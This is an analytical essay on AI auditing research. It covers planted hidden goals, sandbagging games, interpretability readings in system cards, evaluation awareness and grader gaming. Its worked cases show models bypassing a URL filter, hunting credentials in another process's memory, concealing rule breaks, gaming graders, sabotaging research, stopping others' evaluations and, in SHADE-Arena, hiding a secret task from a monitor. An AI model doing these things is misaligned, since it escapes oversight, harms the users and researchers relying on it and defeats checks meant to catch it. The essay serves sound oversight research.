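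*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a higher overall score of 59% on these models, using an add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviours. It lists the next-best method at 53% and the best white-box method at 44%. But Sheshadri and colleagues had already measured 58.0% for their best tool, so the improvement may be very small.

AuditBench has no healthy models either, and an agent that must always make ten guesses can never report that it found nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that did test for false alarms. Two of the five models underperformed on purpose in some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three harmless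 models and cleared one of the two that underperformed. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The researchers warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Anthropic had better results when it tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of conversations.

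Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would detect current Claude models if they were "overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic". The word "overtly" is essential because nobody had trained the saboteurs used to test the audit to hide. The researchers say that subtler sabotage, disguised as honest mistakes, would be much harder to detect, and that a model might behave well whenever it recognises an audit. Within those limits the claim is reasonable, though it rests on three saboteurs.

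### How much is a clean audit worth?

What follows is arithmetic, with an invented starting point. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any audit, that a new model has a hidden goal. Call this chance p. Let d be the probability that the audit detects a hidden goal if there is one, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm if there isn't. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden goal is

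p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Three successes in four attempts suggest a detection rate of 75%, but four attempts are very few. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. With no false alarms, a clean audit would have these effects:

| Detection rate | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | bottom of the interval | 8.3% |
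| 35.5% | AuditBench, ordinary chat | 6.7% |
| 58% | AuditBench, best tool | 4.5% |
| 75% | three teams out of four | 2.7% |
| 99% | top of the interval | 0.1% |

If the true value is at the bottom of the interval, the audit hardly changes anything. Excluding the fourth team because it had less access would make the score three out of three, but the interval would still start at about 29%.

Even these intervals make the evidence look better than it is, because they treat the teams' results as independent samples of how often audits succeed, although all the teams studied the same model. The experiment can give a rough idea of how much auditors differ on that model, but not of how much the difficulty of finding hidden goals varies, which matters more to someone judging a new model. AuditBench suggests that it varies a great deal. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for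 animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64.

For the same reason, repeating an audit may add little. If two audits each had an independent 75% chance of finding a hidden goal, both would miss it only about 6% of the time. But if the auditors' methods don't reveal that kind of flaw, the second audit will probably miss it too.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. If an audit with a 75% detection rate wrongly flagged half of all healthy models, the chance of a problem remaining after a clean result would be 5.3%, compared with 2.7% if there were no false alarms. When the detection rate and the false alarm rate are equal, the audit provides no information. Anthropic's test with the saboteurs produced no false alarms, but it included only two harmless models, so the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0% to 84%.

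### The only cases with known answers

Researchers plant flaws because they can't grade an audit without knowing the right answer. Anthropic gives this reason for its experiments, and it is a good one.

Planted flaws let researchers compare tools on equal terms. Without them, Anthropic would not have learned that a plain search could match its SAE. A tool that misses planted flaws will probably miss some real ones too. But a tool that finds every planted flaw may still miss other kinds, just as an airport baggage screener who spots every dummy pistol in a test may still miss a ceramic knife.

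A success rate measured on planted flaws applies to released models only if natural flaws are no harder to find, and there is some reason to doubt this. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to detect than one that emerged gradually. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this point by describing a method that subtracts a model's original weights from its altered ones and keeps only the strongest direction in the difference, which is enough to isolate a planted behaviour. Auditors of a newly released model have no earlier copy that differs from it by a single flaw.

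Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their opponents trained models directly to underperform, which may have hidden the fault better than an accident of training would. Nobody knows which effect is larger. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell by more than half when researchers changed only how they trained the models, and a natural flaw would differ from the planted ones in many more ways.

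In a more careful account, Marks told VentureBeat that a company wanting to say its model has no hidden goals would give it to the best auditors available, and "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". For readers to judge how much, the company would have to publish the auditors' verdict and their record: the share of planted flaws they find, the kinds of flaw, and how often they report a flaw in a model that has none.

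## What do system cards conclude from looking inside a model?

When a developer examines a model before release, no one has planted a flaw in it, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Anthropic has still reported white-box evidence in its system cards since the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. That model did worse on alignment tests when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. Three cards from 2026 go much further. They cover Claude Mythos Preview (April), Claude Opus 4.8 (May), and Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June), which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Most of their white-box conclusions concern whether the model is aware that it is breaking a rule, taking a test or working for a grade.

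### Features as an alarm

Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results that a grader accepts. During this stage, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and measured SAE features for chosen concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated pipeline flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value in it was high enough to rank in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the feature was active for a mundane reason, such as the model writing a story about a liar. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

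In one of these, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files showing how its work would be scored, and it eventually found some. The feature helped researchers find a troubling transcript among a huge number of them. The label hardly matters for that purpose, because they could confirm the trouble by reading what the model did. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5 in the same way, a probe for "feeling bored" led to a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution and didn't disclose it.

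A feature's label matters a great deal when someone uses it to say what the model thinks. In another episode, Mythos Preview had to make a change that involved deleting files. A bug in the exercise left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worries that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". But the task required deleting the files, and the feature might respond to any workaround or any loss of content. Researchers could test this by checking whether the feature stays inactive when the model empties files with explicit permission, but the system card reports no such comparison.

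Anthropic presents these episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful. They are good evidence of that, but they can't show how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, because they include only transcripts it caught.

### A feature that pushes both ways

Some experiments on Mythos Preview intervened on the model's internal activity instead of only observing it. The researchers collected real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which an earlier version of the model had, without permission, taken an action that was hard to reverse, such as overwriting another developer's work. They cut off each transcript just before the harmful step and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering. Some steering directions came from stories about characters feeling a particular emotion, and others came from prompting a model to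 act out a personality.

Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and destroy more. Adding frustration, paranoia, or traits like "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In sessions the researchers had not steered, the positive emotion directions were more active just before a destructive step than just before a pause for thought in a similar session. Because the steered and unsteered results agree, this is one of the best-supported findings in the three cards. These directions affect whether the model stops to think, which partly explains its destructive behaviour. However, the finding concerns one earlier version of one model and doesn't show that the model felt relaxed.

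In a second experiment, a user asked for a signed piece of code, and the model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user replied, "But you did it before!", the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals throughout.

Turning this feature up unexpectedly made the model stop, declare the task unsafe and refuse. Turning it down also ended the search, but in this case the idea of looking in the other program's memory never came up, and the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase produced more misbehaviour and a larger one produced refusals. Anthropic thinks such features carry both the idea of the forbidden act and a negative connotation, so a small increase makes the idea more available and a large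 one triggers a refusal. As support, it notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions. The similarity is slight, though. The closest direction has a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

The explanation is plausible, and the finding is a warning to anyone who monitors such features. A high reading could mean that the model is about to do something dangerous or about to refuse. An experiment that tested only one high setting, as many did in 2024, would have found only the refusals.

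The researchers also tried to explain how training had changed these behaviors. The finished model cheated on tasks more and was more overeager than it had been before the final stages of training, while concealment and destructive actions fell modestly. The researchers could not attribute the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often shifted during training. In some cases, they found the cause by searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands.

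### When is an active feature awareness?

In a few sessions, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the violation. Anthropic says in its summary that white-box analysis showed these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their words left this unclear. The chapter on model internals examines two of the sessions closely, and the evidence for the claim is stronger in one than in the other.

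In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. A badly written search brought up the answer by accident. The model submitted it without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look, in the words of its written reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were also active, but a reader of the transcript would have reached the same conclusion without them.

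In the other session, the model's words are ambiguous. It gave itself unauthorized file permissions through a hidden instruction that would delete itself after running. It explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which a programmer might reasonably want. The evidence for deception comes from the features and from the activation verbalizer, an early form of Anthropic's tool for turning activations into sentences, which described a "cleanup to avoid detection". As with the false "no macro" marker, the motive could have come from the verbalizer rather than the model, since self-deleting code looks suspicious to almost anyone. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version.

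Anthropic also drew a conclusion from inactive features. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that the exposure was an accident. Elsewhere in the card, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, despite instructions to leave the test files alone. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for one. This time Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. Both readings may be right, but an inactive feature alone can't show whether the concept was absent from the model's processing or the SAE missed it.

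The Mythos 5 system card makes a broader claim. According to its executive summary, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it does so. The list of key findings qualifies this claim with "in some cases". The section on unspoken awareness of misbehaviour describes two cases and gives no rate.

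In the first case, the model needed figures from a website, but its instructions prohibited direct internet access. A filter rejected the address. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. Anthropic's tool described the activations on those fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". That is accurate, but it describes the code equally well, and any programmer who saw the address split up right after the filter had blocked it would say the same.

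In the second case, a user asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described it anyway, and the tool's output repeatedly labeled the description as fabricated. The model's answer was dishonest, but not reckless or destructive in the summary's sense. That leaves one worked example to support the sentence in the executive summary. Anthropic reports no experiment in which it changed the supposed awareness to see what happened. It also cautions that the tool's descriptions alone show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but don't establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

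Knowing which topics a model is representing doesn't show whether it takes its action to be forbidden. A locksmith opening a door for its owner and a burglar breaking in may both be thinking about locks, tools and burglars, but only the burglar takes the entry to be forbidden. Researchers could test for this difference by comparing the same action with and without permission. If the "transgression" signal is equally strong when the user has approved the action, it tracks the kind of action rather than the breaking of a rule. They could also strengthen the signal and see whether the model refrains from the action or admits to it. The experiment on the risky-code feature is a partial test of this second kind, on one transcript from a different model.

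The researchers had made this distinction themselves in April. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting round a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". When the model hunted for credentials, Anthropic found no clear evidence that it knew its actions were wrong, only that it knew they might be unsafe or cross a boundary. The June summary's conclusion requires evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but the available evidence supports only the weaker claim.

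Ordinary monitoring of what Mythos 5 wrote provides better evidence that it sometimes recognizes a violation. On one occasion it disguised the destination of its web traffic to get past a proxy, and wrote in its reasoning that this could count as evading the environment's security controls. So the claim may well be true of some episodes, but less of the evidence for it comes from interpretability than the summary suggests.

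This shift makes the finding sound more alarming, because someone who reads only the summary will picture an agent that knows it is doing wrong and continues. The wording also makes the tools seem more capable than they are, since they appear to have detected this knowing wrongdoing. Anthropic avoided the same step in a case that could have made a far more dramatic headline. During a staged ritual, a tester asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. The model declined and wrote that it wasn't going to sabotage anything, but the tool's descriptions of the same passage included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warned against reading this as the model's real attitude, because the whole conversation was about its autonomy. The model had also used the word "sabotage" in its reply, which may explain why the word appeared in the tool's description.

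The summary could have said, with the same care, that Mythos 5 sometimes breaks rules while pursuing a user's goal, and that in some of these cases its reasoning or activations contain signs that it represents the restriction it is bypassing.

### How often does a model suspect a test?

To measure evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts in which an automated investigator puts the model through invented scenarios. It first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader checked the resulting description for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic also checked the model's written output for such signs. By one or both measures, the model showed awareness in 7.6% of turns. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of awareness.

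The summary gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts. Both numbers appear to be correct, because they count different things. An investigator often rewinds a conversation and tries another line, which creates several branches, and 71.3% of branches contained no unspoken evaluation awareness. Most whole investigations contained some, though Anthropic points out that a few of them end with a debriefing that discusses the test openly. A rate of evaluation awareness is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it counts branches or whole investigations.

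For comparison, the researchers ran the verbalizer on 465 ordinary internal Claude Code sessions. It found signs of awareness in seven of roughly 2,700 turns, or about 0.3%. The gap between 0.3% and 7.6% is much too large to be chance, so the tool is detecting something that differs between tests and normal work. Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real situations with more at stake.

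Anthropic's conclusion from the 29% is less secure. It says the rate is low enough that, together with much other evidence, it has "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". This is the fourth sense of understanding, knowledge of the model's general tendencies, applied to the situations where those tendencies are hardest to know. The chapter on internals reports that awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had great autonomy with much at stake, or stumbled on unethical or dangerous information. Those are the edge cases, so the 71% of branches without awareness must lean towards more ordinary scenarios. In the card's favour, the researchers saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that aroused suspicion and the others.

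In June Anthropic measured whether Mythos 5 took a conversation to be a test, using probes, descriptions of its activations at 300 points per transcript, and the model's own estimate afterwards of how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real use, and all three rose as scenarios became more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly across transcripts. Scenarios built from real Claude Code sessions looked about as natural as real sessions on the probes, but markedly more like tests on the other two measures.

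Anthropic says this could be because evaluation awareness has several aspects or because some of the measurements are poor. The UK AI Security Institute's work on Opus 4.8 shows how much the result can depend on how awareness is measured. When asked, the model could tell tests from real use 79% of the time. It raised the possibility that it was being tested without being asked in 26.3% of runs of one sabotage test and 1.2% of runs of another.

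There may also be a limit to how natural a test can be. One scenario asked a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, a request that a model might doubt even if it were real. Some suspicion during the test would then be harmless, because a real request would arouse it too. Anthropic says it can't yet tell whether this is the case, because it has no reliable collection of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

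### Taking the suspicion away

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a safety report only if it changes how the model behaves. To check whether it does, Anthropic repeated the subtraction experiment it had run on Sonnet 4.5 on all three models and counted how often each one mentioned testing.

The subtraction moderately increased unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning, important omissions and cooperation with misuse in Opus 4.8. Anthropic suggested that evaluation awareness may modestly increase the model's honesty and thoroughness, so some of the honesty seen in the tests may depend on the model's awareness of being tested.

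However, the control results weaken this experiment's evidence. Subtracting any direction from a network's activations disturbs the network, so researchers also subtract directions that should be unrelated to testing. In the cards for the two Mythos models, one such direction came from comparing "The train arrived at the station" with "The train left the station". In the Opus 4.8 experiment, spoken awareness of being tested fell about as much when researchers subtracted one of the unrelated directions as when they subtracted the real ones. This fall was supposed to show that the subtraction had removed the model's suspicion, but the model may have stopped mentioning tests for some other reason while still representing them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the changes in behaviour came from losing the suspicion or from the disturbance.

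The control weakens the reassuring interpretation just as much. Even if the model's behavior had barely changed, that would be reassuring only if the suspicion had really gone.

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the subtraction, as a share of the average size of the activations | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Effect on spoken awareness | fell with all three awareness directions | clearly fell with one of the three |
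| Effect on misbehaviour | moderate rise, mostly in cooperation with misuse | clear rise with the same one direction |
| Meaningless directions | smaller or no significant effects | effects on misbehaviour "comparable or smaller" |

The April result is more informative. Anthropic subtracted about as much as it could from an early version of Mythos Preview without damaging its writing, and the model still behaved better than the unaltered Opus 4.6. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

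Anthropic concludes from the June experiment that evaluation awareness is unlikely to be masking egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of setting it tests, since steering produced no dramatic changes. But the subtraction was a tenth as strong, and two of the three directions didn't clearly reduce even the awareness the model voiced. We would expect those two to have small effects on behaviour, as they did, if the model still suspected it was being tested. Anthropic adds that the directions may also represent other things. Outside researchers had found that subtracting one of them may also change how conversational and friendly the model is.

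In the June cases where the subtraction had its largest effects, Mythos 5 often noted the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one. If that is right, testing whether a model can recognise a harmful request will reveal little about how it responds to one when it thinks nobody is checking.

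The steering experiments show only that, in the scenarios tested, partly suppressing some signs of evaluation awareness made these models behave somewhat worse and revealed no hidden catastrophic behavior.

### Working for the grader

A related worry is that a model may learn during training to please the grader rather than do what the user wanted. The Opus 4.8 card reports that in around 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. The white-box method detected grader awareness, in which the model internally represents that something will score its work, in about 5% of sampled episodes. It detected exploitative awareness, in which the model also adapts its behaviour to the grader, in about 0.5%.

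Most of the 5% consists of episodes in which the model merely represents that a grader exists, which is often true and sometimes obvious from the task, so comparing it with the 0.1% doesn't show that the model hides 98% of its scheming. Comparing 0.5% with 0.1% is fairer, though these figures also come from different methods with different definitions. Anthropic says the 0.5% depends on how it words its instructions to the automated judge and includes cases it considers benign. It also says that its figures may be too low, because it examined only some of the tokens in each transcript, and that they average over training, so they may not describe the finished model.

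The smaller figure also calls for care because a rate of half a percent could be partly noise. The Mythos Preview study suggests this, since the verbalizer's output indicated awareness of testing in about 0.3% of ordinary turns, although that study measured a different concept and counted by turn. The 5% figure is more reliable, and it supports Anthropic's conclusion that written reasoning may not be enough to monitor grader awareness.

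With Mythos 5, Anthropic then investigated what the awareness does. It grouped coding exercises from training by how easily a model could exploit the grader. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in exercises with exploitable graders. Separately built probes gave broadly similar results, though Anthropic again found nothing with SAEs.

The researchers then subtracted directions for grader awareness. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, to advertise its own good conduct, and to announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, and it fell most when they subtracted the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting a judge. These effects are much better evidence than a list of suggestive descriptions. They indicate that Mythos 5 had learned some mannerisms because graders rewarded them, and that its internal representation of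 the grader helped produce them.

It is not the whole cause. When the researchers rewrote the exercises to look more like real work, the mannerisms and the reward declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly. All of this work used another version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says differs from the released one in important ways.

Anthropic sees no reason to think that grader awareness is significantly harming the model's alignment, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic acknowledges that the direct test would be to steer the model towards grader awareness and look for more cheating, and that it didn't run this test. Instead, it reasons that a general tendency to exploit graders would have appeared in the alignment tests, unless evaluation awareness had compromised them. Anthropic's conclusion about graders therefore depends on the suppression experiment, which had a weak subtraction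 and awkward controls.

### What the written reasoning can show

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second model to monitor it. The written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but it includes only the steps the model writes down. Opus 4.8 was among the worst of Anthropic's models at following instructions about what to include in or leave out of its reasoning. Anthropic found this reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor.

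That argument covers deliberate concealment but not thoughts the model simply never writes down, which made up most of the grader awareness in Opus 4.8. In Mythos 5's training, too, a monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the white-box tool did.

A test called SHADE-Arena shows how much detecting harmful behavior can depend on a model's habits. The model receives an ordinary task and a harmful one, and has to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Mythos 5 attempted the harmful task in nearly every run. When the monitor could see its reasoning, the model almost never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the secret task there, even though it had been instructed not to and warned that the monitor would be reading. When the monitor could see only its visible outputs, the model succeeded 14.4% of the time.

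Anthropic says that Mythos 5's original score underestimates its ability to hide. To check whether the model's reasoning gives it away, as that score suggests, Anthropic ran an automated search for extra instructions that would help the model. The best of them imposed a rigid template on the reasoning, with no room to discuss the secret task. Success rose from near zero to 9.2%, although the model did not try more often. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but a few added lines of prompt recovered much of the advantage of hidden reasoning.

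The reasoning may also be getting harder to read. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, full of jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible. In April, Anthropic had called Mythos Preview's reasoning generally legible and predictive of its actions, but also disclosed an incident that could have influenced how that model and other recent ones use their reasoning.

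Written reasoning is much better evidence that a model is misbehaving than that it is behaving well. Mythos 5 wrote that it was working around a network restriction, which gave the monitors something definite to act on. But when it wrote that it was only checking whether the network was reachable, its next command split the address to get past the filter.

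## What does the verdict that a model is well aligned rest on?

White-box findings are only part of the evidence for a system card's overall verdict on how well aligned the model is, which is what most readers take away. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures". It also warned that, without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. It thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, and rated that risk as very low but higher than before.

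Anthropic reconciles these statements by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Suppose a new model takes harmful actions half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it five times as many tasks. They will see two and a half times as many harmful actions, and each may do more damage because the model is more capable.

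The verdict that a model is well aligned combines claims that need different evidence. Test results can show that a model scored better than its predecessors. They show that it has better tendencies only if the tests reliably predict how it behaves elsewhere. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on what people use the model for, how closely they watch it, and how much risk they are willing to take.

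### How the automated audit works

Many of the scores come from an automated behavioural audit. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. An investigator, itself a language model, builds a situation around each description. It can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, and invent tools and their results. It can also insert replies that the tested model never wrote, which is known as prefilling. Because the investigator can rewind a conversation and take it in a different direction, one session may contain dozens of conversations. Two investigators each worked through the list, which made about 2,300 sessions for every model tested. In some sessions the tested model used real programs on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

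Another language model, the judge, then reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures. These include cooperation with misuse, deceiving the user, flattery, reckless use of tools, self-preservation and signs of misaligned goals. It also scores warmth, humour and intellectual depth. Anthropic reports that attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and that behaviour related to deception fell by more than half.

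One model's scores are harder to interpret on their own than in comparison with another model's. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that the judge applies almost every measure to every transcript, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The average on any measure therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic calls the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models".

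An average also hides how serious the worst cases were. If one transcript in a hundred scored 10 for deception and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.09. It would be the same if nine in a hundred scored 2 and the rest scored 1. This matters for Mythos Preview because Anthropic's main worry about it was rare but serious behaviour.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour in the automated assessment as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The scores support "similar", but they can't establish "low", because their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. The system card provides some other support for "low", reporting that the tests produced few examples of even debatably concerning actions that Mythos 5 took entirely on its own initiative. But the announcement's definition of misaligned behaviour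 also includes helping users with misuse, and the card reports that Mythos 5 still knowingly gave some such help.

The April verdict has exceptions too, and the word "essentially" leaves room for them. The testing company Andon Labs put an earlier version of Mythos Preview in a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses, where only the most profitable would survive. The model made one competitor dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off supplies to control the competitor's prices. Neither of the older Claude models in the competition did anything like this. Anthropic had done little testing of its own in such settings, and said it regretted that Andon Labs had not been able to test the final version.

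### Do better scores mean better tendencies?

One reason to doubt the verdict is that a judge may share the faults of the model it judges. Mythos Preview investigated and judged its own behaviour in half of the sessions. Anthropic had previously given these roles to older models to reduce the risk of favouritism, but Mythos Preview was far better at provoking concerning behaviour. As a check, a version of Opus 4.6 with fewer restrictions took both roles in the other half. The choice of investigator and judge never turned a significant result in Mythos Preview's favour into a significant result against it, or the reverse.

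That is fairly good evidence against favouritism, but both judges were Claude models, so they could have agreed because both failed to flag the same subtle kind of manipulation.

A better reply comes from Petri, an open-source version of the audit that works with any company's models. To compare models with it, Anthropic averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An early version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on the safety measures. In June, Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, ran a newer version of Petri with the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and other recent Claude models tied for first on nearly all of the six measures.

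However, Petri's users and tools are all simulated, and Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test more often than other companies' models did. If suspecting a test makes a model behave better, the comparison is biased in Claude's favour. In its summary, Anthropic says without qualification that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". That claim is broader than the result, which covers six measures in simulated conversations.

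Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to review a draft of the June assessment, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. The review described the draft as fair and accurate. It also usefully pointed out that staff had expected some of the worse results as side effects of improving the model in other ways, and that the draft did not explain those decisions. But the review referred to "my alignment properties", although the assessment was about a different model, and Anthropic thought its tone was somewhat warmer than the concerns it listed warranted. It does not provide the assurance that a review by outside experts with the same access would.

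Repeated testing creates a different problem. Anthropic runs the audit regularly during training, and it changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to reckless behaviour. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the final scores harder to interpret. A developer that keeps testing and adjusting until a version passes will end up with a version that passes, whether or not the underlying fault has gone. Suppose that a faulty version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is

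1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%, if their results are independent. Successive versions of one model have a lot in common, so the real effect would be smaller. But training can also fix a fault in the situations that developers test and leave it in others, and luck has nothing to do with that.

Anthropic says that, apart from its review of training transcripts, none of the assessments in the April card share their tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. An investigator that improvises is also harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. Both points make it unlikely that the model just learned the right answers, but they don't remove the effect of selection. A developer could still keep adjusting a model until the developer's best investigators stop finding problems.

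Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the April card, offers an argument that depends less on test scores. Earlier models such as Opus 4.6 were not good enough at concealment to hide dangerous goals reliably across a huge amount of use. Nobody saw signs of such goals after release, so Anthropic's way of making models probably doesn't tend to produce them. The company gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than usual. It also concedes that a model could in principle decide never to risk getting caught, though it finds this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6. The argument is reasonable for models that consistently pursue dangerous goals, but it provides little evidence about recklessness, which was what went wrong with Mythos Preview.

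The strongest evidence on whether the tests resemble real use comes from Anthropic's internal use of its own model. In February 2026 the company held back an early version of Mythos Preview from widespread internal use for 24 hours while researchers ran about a dozen sets of checks, including a larger automated audit. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Over the following weeks, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation, and it stopped all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal material on a public website, which the user had not wanted.

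Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use. This behaviour occurred in very long working sessions on networked computers, which the investigator struggles to imitate. It is also so rare that researchers need a great many transcripts to see it. The episode is useful evidence about audits because, unlike in experiments with planted flaws, the fault was natural and nobody knew about it in advance. It is only one case, but the audit missed how serious the fault was.

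Anthropic attributes the incidents to the model's greater capability and wider use rather than to any decline in alignment, because every version scored better than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolate a model's tendencies. But tests of this kind had just failed to reveal how serious the problem was. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic attributes the rise in incidents mostly to wider use but also, to a lesser extent, to "incrementally worse behavior along these lines" in early versions. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the first. If it is right, the early versions had become slightly worse in the respect that mattered most, even though they scored better on the tests.

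Anthropic then added tests closer to real use. In one, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each continued real programming sessions that researchers had cut off just before a destructive step, as in the steering experiments. Anthropic points out that this method favours a new model, because a model that misbehaved just as often but in different situations would look better than it was. To reduce the bias, the researchers used sessions from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, though the size of its advantage depended heavily on the set. In a separate test with simulated tools, the final model took destructive actions 0.3% of the time.

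The April evidence supports a more limited verdict: "Mythos Preview scored better than our earlier models on most measures, in the situations we could test. In real use, early versions did serious things that we had not expected from our tests, and we have seen far fewer such incidents with the final version."

### Seven times as likely to sabotage research?

Simula compared the June card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't assess the models themselves. Its researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. They found similar limits in the other companies' cards. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test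 questions during training, but also reported that Anthropic had stopped giving certain details.

Simula mainly criticizes Anthropic for reporting worse safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". For example, it cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

The multiple is right, but Simula omits an essential condition, which is that the test starts with a prefilled record of the model already sabotaging a research project. The researchers then see whether the model continues. The institute's figures, which Anthropic prints in the card, are 14% for Mythos 5, 2% for Mythos Preview, and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 research work without such a record, it never sabotaged anything. Simula describes the model as actively working against attempts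 to test it, which suggests that the model started the sabotage.

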